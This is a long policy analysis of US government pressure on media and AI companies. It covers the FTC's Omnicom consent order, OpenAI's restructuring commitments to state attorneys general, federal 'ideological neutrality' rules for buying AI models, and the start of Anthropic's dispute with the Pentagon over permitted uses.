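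Ownership probably mattered more for how long the changes lasted. Paramount's promises passed to its new owner, Ellison, who had made them personally and then hired an editor likely to carry them out. He would have had little reason to undo them even if the FCC had lost interest. Much of what has happened at CBS News since October 2025 may therefore reflect his taste, with government pressure having only helped make it possible. At Disney, nobody wanted Kimmel gone for reasons of their own, so there was no one inside the company to defend the suspension once it became costly.

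Viewers could also see that ABC had taken a famous host off the air overnight after an official's threat. Those who objected knew which subscription to cancel and how to tell whether the protest had worked. When an editor never commissions a story, the public has nothing comparable to protest. Even the Salvadoran prison report became a public dispute only because CBS had already advertised it and a correspondent's memo leaked.

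## Antitrust and charity-law approvals: the Omnicom order and OpenAI's restructuring

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviews mergers for their effect on competition. Unlike the FCC, it has no general duty to protect the public interest, so if it wants a promise about speech, it has to describe the speech as a competition problem. It did this in 2025, when Omnicom and another advertising company wanted to merge. Later that year, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their oversight of charities to obtain commitments from OpenAI about how it makes safety decisions.

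### The Omnicom order

In December 2024 Omnicom agreed to buy Interpublic for $13.5 billion. Both owned agencies that buy advertising space for large companies. Omnicom ranked third in that business by revenue and Interpublic fourth. Their merger would create the largest such group and cut the number of big ones from six to five. Antitrust officials worry about mergers like this partly because fewer rivals can collude more easily. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described collusion in which agencies agree to keep their clients' advertisements off certain websites, rather than the usual concern that rivals will raise prices together.

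An advertising agency that keeps its clients' ads off a popular website puts itself at a disadvantage if rival agencies can still reach the site's audience. If all the large agencies do it together, none has that disadvantage. The site then earns less and publishes less, its readers lose a source of news or opinion, and ad space on other sites may cost more. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, cited the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) as evidence that this had happened before. GARM was an advertising-industry project that both merging companies had helped to found, and congressional investigators had accused it of trying to cut off revenue from outlets it disapproved of. Ferguson took no position on whether GARM had broken the law.

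The FTC did not have to prove its allegations. Its staff drafted a complaint, and the companies signed a consent order without admitting a violation. Ferguson argued that joint action against disfavoured publishers amounts to an agreement not to compete on quality, but acknowledged that getting a court to agree "could take years". Companies trying to close a merger can rarely wait that long, so an agency can get them to accept a term about speech without testing its theory before a judge.

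The June 2025 draft order covered political and ideological viewpoints. After public comments, the FTC (2025) approved a final version 2–0 in September, with one commissioner recused. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* noted that the final version appeared to go further than the draft. The restricted grounds in the final *Decision and Order* include judgements that news is "misinformation" or biased, a publisher's adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party, and its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. Fraudulent content is exempt.

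Omnicom may not agree with third parties to steer advertising on those grounds, and its media-buying agencies may not rely on lists that sort publishers on the same grounds. Clients can still choose where their own advertisements appear. If a bank tells Omnicom to keep its advertisements off a site the bank considers unreliable, Omnicom may draw up a list for the bank and follow it. But it may not offer that list to an airline, or apply a ready-made list of its own to every client.

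Omnicom must file annual reports for five years, including a count of how often each publisher appears on lists that clients requested for political reasons. It must also pay a monitor, approved by FTC staff, who takes complaints from outsiders and reports to the commission. Omnicom agreed not to object unreasonably to FTC subpoenas in investigations of media buying, which limits its ability to resist the agency later. The order lasts ten years. Clients remain free to avoid a publisher, but some may hesitate if they know the FTC will see the counts.

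### Competition or expression

Ferguson argues that the order protects competition without restricting anyone's speech, since no client has to advertise anywhere it doesn't want to. The law gives this argument some support. The law firm Steptoe cites a 1945 case in which the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to the Associated Press, whose members could block their competitors from joining. The Court held that press freedom does not include a freedom to combine to keep others from publishing. The American Action Forum, a think tank, also explains that a coordinated refusal is more worrying than a lone one because agencies that act together avoid the competitive pressure that would discipline an agency acting alone.

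But the remedy doesn't fit that theory very well. A rule against collusion would forbid agreements between rivals, but this one also covers lists that Omnicom draws up alone. Ferguson answered that ready-made lists encourage advertisers to join boycotts that agencies and outside groups have coordinated. That could be true of a list that every agency shares, but it is much less convincing for one that Omnicom devises and keeps to itself. The order also does nothing about collusion on prices, although Ferguson named higher prices as a danger of such mergers. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* similarly complains that the FTC ignored the more likely harms to competition.

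Sperry (2026), in *Censorship-by-Proxy*, objects that officials can influence speech by pressuring the businesses that pay for it. Advertisers subsidise much of what people read and watch, so a rule about where their money goes also affects publishers and the companies that rate them. Sperry works at the International Center for Law & Economics, which takes corporate funding, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The Omnicom order is not strictly a viewpoint condition, because on its face it protects left-wing and right-wing sites equally. But it stops the company from acting by default on its own opinion that a publisher is unreliable.

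Elon Musk's company X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, which had created GARM, and several large advertisers on a similar boycott theory. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026 because X had not shown a harm that antitrust law recognises, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). Boyle wrote that X's only complaint was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", in a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), which defended one of the advertisers. The ruling doesn't settle whether the FTC's theory is valid, since private plaintiffs must prove a kind of injury that the government need not. But it suggests that the FTC would have faced a serious challenge if Omnicom had gone to court.

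### The investigation of Media Matters

Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. X sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded its records. Federal courts blocked both demands as probable retaliation. In May 2025, a month before the Omnicom settlement, the FTC demanded Media Matters' financial records, details of how it evaluates news sources, and its communications with other groups that track misinformation. The FTC did not include the legally required explanation of the suspected violation.

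Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025, and two of three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend her ruling in October. The majority in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) noted that shortly before becoming chairman, Ferguson had promised to investigate advertiser boycotts and stand up to "the radical left." He had also hired senior staff who had publicly insulted Media Matters. The judges stressed that the case was at an early stage and its facts were probably unique.

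Normally the recipient of such a demand must wait for the FTC to ask a court to enforce it before challenging it. The judges let Media Matters challenge the demand earlier because it was already causing harm. Other groups had stopped working with Media Matters, and its own staff had held back from reporting on the speech restrictions that the FTC had made a condition of the Omnicom merger.

The appeals court never gave a final ruling. After a hearing in April 2026, the FTC tried to drop its appeal, saying settlements with three more advertising agencies meant it no longer needed the documents (MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026)). It also dropped a similar demand to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites (MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters*). In May the FTC withdrew the Media Matters demand and promised never to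 issue a substantially similar one, according to Media Matters (2026). Media Matters was able to hold out partly because, unlike Omnicom, it had no merger waiting for the FTC's consent.

### OpenAI's commitments to two states

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general make sure charities use their assets for their stated purposes. California and Delaware therefore had a say in OpenAI's proposal to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a public purpose. OpenAI's original plan would have made the nonprofit a separate philanthropy with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a group that monitors the restructuring.

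Both states agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised plan. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26 per cent, worth $130 billion. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important to be a rule, in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If delaying a new model would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, the directors are not supposed to weigh that loss against the model's risks.

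The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a release. Within a year, the nonprofit needed at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify Delaware before significantly changing its governance, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

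The two attorneys general are the main outside enforcers, and both have said they will watch OpenAI closely. Users and campaigners can complain to them but generally can't sue over a charity's obligations. The nonprofit can also remove directors who ignore the rules, though one critic, Weissman, told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Violations would be hard to prove, because directors who want to release a model for the money can usually describe the release as good for humanity.

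These commitments govern who makes safety decisions and what they may consider. The committee could hold back a model that gives dangerous chemistry advice, but it would do so on its own judgement, and the states did not dictate what the model says. Skydance's promises to the FCC dealt more directly with content, since they covered the range of viewpoints in its programmes and complaints of bias in its news.

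In September 2025, while their review was pending, the attorneys general told OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers (AP News' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025)). Later that month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive and by the company's response to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The lawsuit had already given OpenAI a strong reason to act, and protecting children isn't a matter of political opinion. But an official who disliked a chatbot's politics could apply pressure in the same way, without the final agreement mentioning it.

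### Mergers of AI companies

Many of the largest AI transactions have been investments or partnerships, which may escape full merger review. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for such a review. In the United States, two large technology mergers with some connection to AI ended in settlements that year. The FTC required Synopsys and Ansys, which make software for designing chips and other products, to sell some overlapping products. The Justice Department's settlement over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks called for HPE to sell a wireless business and license some of Juniper's AI networking software.

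The main published terms of those two settlements concern competition between products and set no rules for a model's answers or refusals. The settlements are weak evidence of what officials would ask of a chatbot developer, because neither merger involved a leading one. They also do not rule out conditions on model behaviour in other deals.

The FTC's leaders have given mixed signals. In *A New Season at the FTC*, Commissioner Holyoak (2025) argued that the agency should avoid misguided enforcement against AI companies but use its existing powers against "Big Tech censorship". Holyoak later voted for the Omnicom order. Officials could treat a chatbot's refusal to repeat a disputed claim as either a product choice or censorship.

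### Shared safety standards as collusion

Antitrust law could most obviously affect a model's answers by restricting agreements between developers. The FTC has already applied this reasoning to advertising. In April 2026 it and eight states sued three more agency groups, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, and filed settlements with them. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) alleged that the six largest groups had adopted a common "Brand Safety Floor", a minimum standard for where advertisements could appear, which covered misinformation. The FTC accepted that advertisers need protection from unsuitable sites, but objected that the agencies should have competed to provide it. It quoted a trade-association executive saying that on safety, agencies "have to put competition aside".

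Suppose the leading AI developers agreed that their chatbots would all refuse to discuss a disputed claim about vaccines. On the FTC's reasoning in the Omnicom case, they would have stopped competing over how well their models handle the subject, and customers who wanted a different approach could not get one from any of them. Good intentions would not be a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

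The theory is much weaker against most joint work by developers. If companies share a test for whether a model helps with biological weapons, each is still free to decide what to do with the result. Courts usually weigh the benefits of common technical standards against their harm to competition. Similar refusals do not prove an agreement, since companies facing the same risks often reach the same policy separately. An agreement to delay more capable models would be easier to challenge, because it would directly limit what customers could buy.

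A merger settlement could go further than any of this, as Omnicom's did. To get a merger approved, an AI developer might promise not to use outside reliability ratings when its chatbot chooses news sources, unless a business customer asked for them. Antitrust law would not normally impose that rule on a company acting alone. Raising a free-speech objection would put the merger at risk, although the developer's objection would be stronger than an advertising agency's because choosing sources for an answer is closer to editing than buying advertising space is.

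The FTC's theory has changed the advertising industry without a trial. WPP settled through the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC announced that Havas, the last of the six groups, later accepted a similar order. GARM had closed in 2024, saying that the allegations against it had drained its resources. X's lawsuit over the alleged boycott failed a year and a half later.

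## US purchasing rules on "ideological neutrality" in AI

Purchasing rules apply to every company that wants to sell to the government, not just those that sign a merger settlement, and officials can write them without waiting for a deal to review. In July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Over the next fifteen months, officials turned this order into guidance for agencies and then into contract terms. The government's central purchasing agency dropped most of the language about ideology from the clause it eventually adopted, but that language remains in the order.

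### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It opens with three failures by unnamed AI models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, America's founders and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. According to a third model's answers, a user should not "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first model is recognisably Google's Gemini. Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people in February 2024 after users shared the results.

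The order's three examples are different kinds of problem. A picture that shows the founders as the wrong race contains a factual error, and a school or museum of any politics would object to it. Granting a request for some races and refusing it for another is unequal treatment. The nuclear question is a moral puzzle that no agency needs a model to solve. Two of the examples involve pictures, although the order's rules apply to language models.

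The order sets out two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

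That exception makes the second principle less strict than the order's title suggests. Trump told budget officials to let suppliers disclose ideological judgements by sharing a system prompt, a specification or test results. A developer could therefore comply with the ban on hidden judgements by telling users that its model favoured carbon taxes, although an agency could still object that the model wasn't neutral.

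The order's general wording about partisanship is even-handed, but the only ideology it names is DEI, which it defines to include the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. It has no matching list of ideas from the other side of politics, and to that extent it sets a condition based on viewpoint. The order also does not explain how a supplier should distinguish explaining a concept from incorporating it. An analyst who asks a chatbot what sociologists mean by systemic racism, for example, needs an answer that uses the concept.

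Agencies must also write a financial penalty into their contracts. If a supplier breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of decommissioning the model, or taking it out of service. The order sets no limit on this cost, which could exceed what the supplier earned from the sale if, for example, the agency has built the model into software that handles benefit claims.

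The order states that officials should be "hesitant" to regulate how AI models work in the private market. Yet it directs agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the two principles, and developers often sell the same underlying model to agencies and private customers.

### The December 2025 memorandum

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, 120 days to write guidance. Its director, Russell Vought, signed memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, after 141 days. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", so it names no particular ideology.

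At a minimum, agencies must ask every supplier of a language model for its usage policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model (often called a model card), user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this.

An agency may decide it needs more information about some tools, such as a public chatbot. It can ask for the system prompt, particularly any instructions for handling evidence that is contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask which kinds of output the filters block and how the developer tested for bias, including the results. One such test gives the model matched pairs of political prompts. The agency can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. This includes US states, so a developer that adjusted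 its model to satisfy a California law might have to disclose that change to a federal agency.

Vought also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, making suppliers hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that would let someone else run a copy. Any extra requests should concern actions directly relevant to the principles. Agencies should also consider what a tool is for, since neutrality will probably matter less than truthfulness in a model that summarises cybersecurity incidents. A reseller may not have the information an agency wants, because resellers depend on the developer's willingness to help.

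Most of these requests are reasonable, because they would help a buyer understand why a model answers political questions as it does without telling the developer which answer to give. The penalties put more pressure on suppliers. Vought advised agencies to describe the requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier to end a contract when a supplier refuses to correct a violation. This wording may also matter under the False Claims Act, because courts ask whether a falsehood was material. The Act lets the government recover triple damages from suppliers that knowingly make false claims for payment. A supplier that certified its chatbot as neutral would be taking a legal risk, because the memorandum barely defines the term.

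From 11 December, every new solicitation or order for a language model had to include terms on both principles. Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract. By 11 March 2026, agencies had to update purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violated the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

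National-security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose from a separate demand about permitted uses.

### Three versions of one contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other agencies place orders, so its standard terms apply to suppliers across much of the government. In 2026 it wrote a new clause for language models, numbered 552.239-7001. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March and a revised draft on 17 June. It announced the final version on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts.

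Most of the clause deals with who owns government data and how suppliers must protect it, but several terms concern model output. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the two drafts for the law firm Jenner & Block. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quoted the main changes in the final text.

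| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological judgements | Supplier makes "commercial efforts" to keep the model neutral and must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements; names DEI | Supplier must "ensure" neutrality; lists banned methods, such as fine-tuning and system prompts; no mention of DEI | Most neutrality language gone; supplier makes "reasonable efforts" at accurate, factual answers |
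| Refusals and developer policies | Model must not refuse because of the developer's discretionary policies; government may use it for "any lawful Government purpose" | Ban on refusals gone; government may use the model only within the contract's purpose and scope | Clause overrides conflicting developer policies, as in both drafts |
| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks that the government need not disclose | Same, but the government must explain its basis if it acts against a supplier over bias | Government may test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses |
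| Suspension | Until the supplier deals with performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Notice of model changes | Within 7 days of finding that a change increases bias or weakens guardrails; 30 days ahead for planned changes of AI system | Similar periods, plus prompt notice of emergency changes | Within 7 days for material changes that increase bias, weaken guardrails or make answers less truthful |
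| Termination costs | Reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage of contract value that the contracting officer fills in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft was stricter than the order it implemented. GSA restored the reference to DEI and left out the exception for judgements that users prompt or can see, so a supplier could no longer comply by disclosing them. The order had also allowed suppliers a reasonable time to correct a violation, but the draft allowed none, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also required suppliers to follow future OMB directives on AI "to the maximum extent possible" when the government asked.

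The same draft would have barred models from refusing requests because of the supplier's or developer's "discretionary policies". Together with the licence for any lawful government purpose, this ban resembled the "all lawful uses" term in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But GSA added that the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, which would have limited its effect considerably. A supplier would have had to remove a system prompt line telling the model not to discuss immigration, or a filter that blocked answers about explosives for policy reasons, but could have kept a refusal learned in post-training if only retraining would remove it.

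Some of those filters protect the agency as well as the developer. GSA evidently recognised this, because the same draft that would have let an agency override a model's safety guardrails also required suppliers to warn the government within seven days if a change weakened them.

GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June, according to Pullin and colleagues and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists the ban among the terms that stayed. This is probably a mistake, because the June licence, as described in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, covers access to the model, authorised users and integration with government systems, none of which concerns refusals.

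On neutrality, however, the June draft was the strictest of the three. It required suppliers to "ensure" that a model followed the principles, whereas the March draft required only commercial efforts. GSA also listed ways a supplier might introduce an ideological judgement, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), system prompts and the documents a model retrieves before answering. A reseller would have had to guarantee the neutrality of another company's model, even if the reseller had never seen the training data.

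The final text requires the supplier to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively and to acknowledge uncertainty. According to Will, the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements are mostly gone. GSA kept something close to the first principle and dropped most of the second.

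The final clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This is narrower than a government right to use the AI for any lawful purpose. For instance, a usage policy against tracking protesters would be overridden only if it conflicted with something the clause required. Wiley does not report that the ban on refusals has returned.

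The final text is worse for suppliers in one respect, because it lets the government suspend a model at any time. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with its performance problems. GSA also kept its tests for "unsolicited ideological content", so an agency could stop using a model because of its political content without showing that the supplier had broken any term. The legal difference may be small, since agencies could already end most contracts for convenience. But suppliers still have reason to worry about how the government measures neutrality, even though they no longer have to promise it.

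The cap on termination costs is a clearer gain for suppliers. If an agency ends a $2 million order for cause, the supplier owes at most $500,000 for decommissioning, even if the order is part of a $50 million contract. In June the cap was a share of the contract's value, and each contracting officer would have chosen the percentage.

The duty to report changes is in all three versions and could take a lot of work. A developer that updates its model every few weeks has to check whether each update makes the model more biased, but GSA has not said how to measure bias. Most developers will presumably rely on their own tests, so two could make similar changes and only one report them.

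### One question under two versions

Suppose an employee at the Department of Housing and Urban Development asks the department's chatbot whether discrimination explains the racial gap in mortgage approvals. The chatbot replies that much of the gap disappears once researchers account for credit scores, income and debt, and that they disagree about what explains the rest. It then adds, without being asked, that lenders should do more to close the gap.

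Under the June draft, the first part of the answer would satisfy the truth-seeking principle because it reports the evidence and acknowledges uncertainty. The unrequested recommendation is a political judgement, and whether it broke the rules would depend partly on its source. If the supplier had written a system prompt telling the model to promote equity in lending, that would be a clear violation. If the recommendation resulted from the model's training text, nobody would have embedded the judgement intentionally. An official could still object, because the supplier would have to ensure that the model was a neutral tool.

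A strict official might also object to the first part, arguing that treating discrimination as a possible cause already favours an ideology. Another might object if the chatbot left discrimination out. The supplier would receive written notice and a chance to correct the problem. If it failed to, it could lose the contract and owe decommissioning costs up to the cap.

Under the final clause, the agency would ask whether the supplier had made reasonable efforts to get factual answers right. One stray recommendation at the end of an accurate summary would be weak evidence that the supplier hadn't. But the government's automated tests might flag the recommendation as unsolicited ideological content, and the agency could suspend the chatbot the same day. If the employee had asked what lenders should do, the recommendation would not be unsolicited, and the test should treat it differently.

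A supplier can't safely avoid political trouble by blocking every sensitive subject. Suppose the chatbot refuses to discuss race and lending at all. The March draft would have forbidden this if the refusal came from a removable filter. The final clause appears to have no such ban, but it requires reasonable efforts to make the model respond to requests for factual information. A blanket refusal to discuss a large body of economic research would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

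The easiest fix is a line in the department's system prompt telling the model to describe the evidence and recommend policies only when asked.

### The case for the rules and the objections

A customer may choose what to buy, and taxpayers should not have to pay for a tool that lectures its users. If a company buys a chatbot to answer questions about pensions, it can reject one that keeps recommending a candidate, and few people would call that censorship. Agencies have an additional reason to care, because a model's slant may influence their staff's decisions about benefits or permits, and citizens can't switch to another government. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to models that lean right. It supports the final clause, which is mainly about accuracy, better than it supports an order that singles out one set of ideas.

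Suppliers have difficulty knowing what neutrality requires. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called GSA's implementation of the principles infeasible and asked GSA to require commercially reasonable efforts instead. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised major objections to the June draft, and the principles were one of the main points in dispute, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

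The mortgage example suggests that companies have a point about vagueness, although their complaints deserve some discounting because they dislike liability of any kind. An official who considers systemic racism an ideological dogma would grade the same answer differently from one who considers it a research finding. The supplier has to satisfy whichever official has the job, and a later administration might label different ideas as dogma.

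Defenders can reply that government contracts are full of broad standards, and that a rule precise enough to settle every political answer would involve officials much more deeply in what models say. Trump's order told OMB to avoid "over-prescription", possibly for the same reason. This argument is convincing when misjudging the standard costs the supplier little. It was much less convincing in June, when suppliers had to guarantee the result and did not know how high the cap on their costs would be. GSA at least partly addressed this objection by adopting a reasonable-efforts standard.

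GSA made no similar concession on its tests. The Business Software Alliance had asked it to use widely available evaluation methods instead of its own undisclosed standards. GSA has a good reason to keep its questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass without changing how it answers anything else. That reason doesn't apply to the scoring rules, which GSA could publish with a few sample questions, as examination boards do. Without them, a supplier whose model fails may not know whether the answers were inaccurate or an official disliked them.

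Many federal suppliers also sell models that they did not develop. The Business Software Alliance said these companies usually can't impose federal terms on the developer, and three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, raised a related concern about liability in a June letter to GSA. These contracting problems also affect content, because a reseller that can't retrain a model can still instruct it to avoid politics, and may do so even where a careful answer would serve the agency better. GSA's final text eased the burden somewhat by requiring these companies to pass the clause's terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. But they must also use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, a stricter standard than the due diligence required in the June draft.

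Critics also worry that the rules will change the chatbots that the public uses. In July 2025, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to leading AI developers, arguing that the administration was unconstitutionally using its political power to alter what chatbots say and urging the companies to resist. Under the Supreme Court's decisions on funding conditions, his constitutional argument is stronger if the rules control what a developer offers everyone than if they cover only what federal staff see.

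Whether the rules affect the models the public uses depends on how developers choose to comply. A system prompt for federal users would confine the effect to government, and the order disclaims any intent to regulate the private market. However, running separate versions costs money. The Business Software Alliance, objecting to another part of the clause, warned that separate government and commercial configurations would add significant engineering and compliance costs. A developer could avoid much of that expense by training one model to satisfy its strictest large customer, and the public would then get the same model.

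In July 2026, before GSA had finished the clause, Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to examine how their models handle politically and socially sensitive questions, and to discuss content-moderation policies and safety guardrails with the models' providers. This was sensible legal advice, but it can also lead to anticipatory compliance, because a developer that hears the same concern from several resellers may change its model before any official has complained about an answer.

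GSA's revisions show that suppliers had some success when they objected together and in public. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence in the June draft but asked for further changes, and GSA then made several that the industry wanted. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier commenters were relieved after the final version appeared but still worried about how it would work in practice. A single company with a contract at stake would have had a harder time objecting.

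### Putting the rules into effect

The executive order and M-26-04, which GSA's clause does not repeal, still require agencies to include terms on both principles when they buy language models. An agency that orders through GSA may therefore have to add its own neutrality term.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires the department's contracting officers to insert a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" into new contracts where AI is a predominant function. The department issued these instructions on 8 May, about two months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their policies. Suppliers must pass the clause on to subcontractors at every tier and submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. Non-compliance can end the contract. The instructions exclude contracts for managing and operating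 the department's sites, which include most of the national laboratories, because officials had not yet worked out how to apply the principles to research.

The Energy Department defines neutrality much as OMB does. Its definition does not mention DEI and includes the exception for judgements that users prompt or can readily see. A company selling the same model to both agencies could therefore be required to make reasonable efforts at accuracy under its GSA contract and neutrality under its Energy Department contract.

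GSA adopted its clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that stays in force until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. It planned to add the clause to its main schedule of pre-negotiated contracts in an update on 6 November 2026. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

Some kinds of enforcement would be hard for outsiders to see. A termination for cause might lead to a public dispute over who pays, but an agency could also quietly suspend a chatbot, ask the supplier to change a system prompt with only an email as a record, or choose another supplier in the next competition. If the agency had run its own undisclosed tests, the losing supplier might not have the evidence behind the decision.

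## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses

GSA dropped its "any lawful Government purpose" language in June 2026. The Pentagon had pressed a similar demand much harder. Early in 2026, it told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, and when Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it excludes the product from covered government systems. Two courts have since ruled on the Pentagon's conduct and disagree about whether it punished Anthropic for its opinions.

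### From a $200 million contract to a ban

The fullest account of the facts is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

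In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials said Anthropic would first have to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this a general policy by ordering "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

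Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

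At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred even a caterer for an army base from using Claude.

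Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter about the decision the next day, but did not see the determination itself until after it had sued. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California order dates this instruction to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. The Treasury, the State Department, GSA and several other agencies had already begun cutting off access on Trump's instruction. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

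### Contract terms, refusals and public statements

Officials objected to Anthropic's contract, its model's behaviour and its public statements, and often treated the three as one problem. But their formal demand concerned only the contract, in which they wanted Anthropic to replace its usage policy with permission for any lawful use.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce that policy on military systems and could not see what users there asked Claude to do. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift through millions of Americans' location records, Anthropic would not have found out unless somebody told it.

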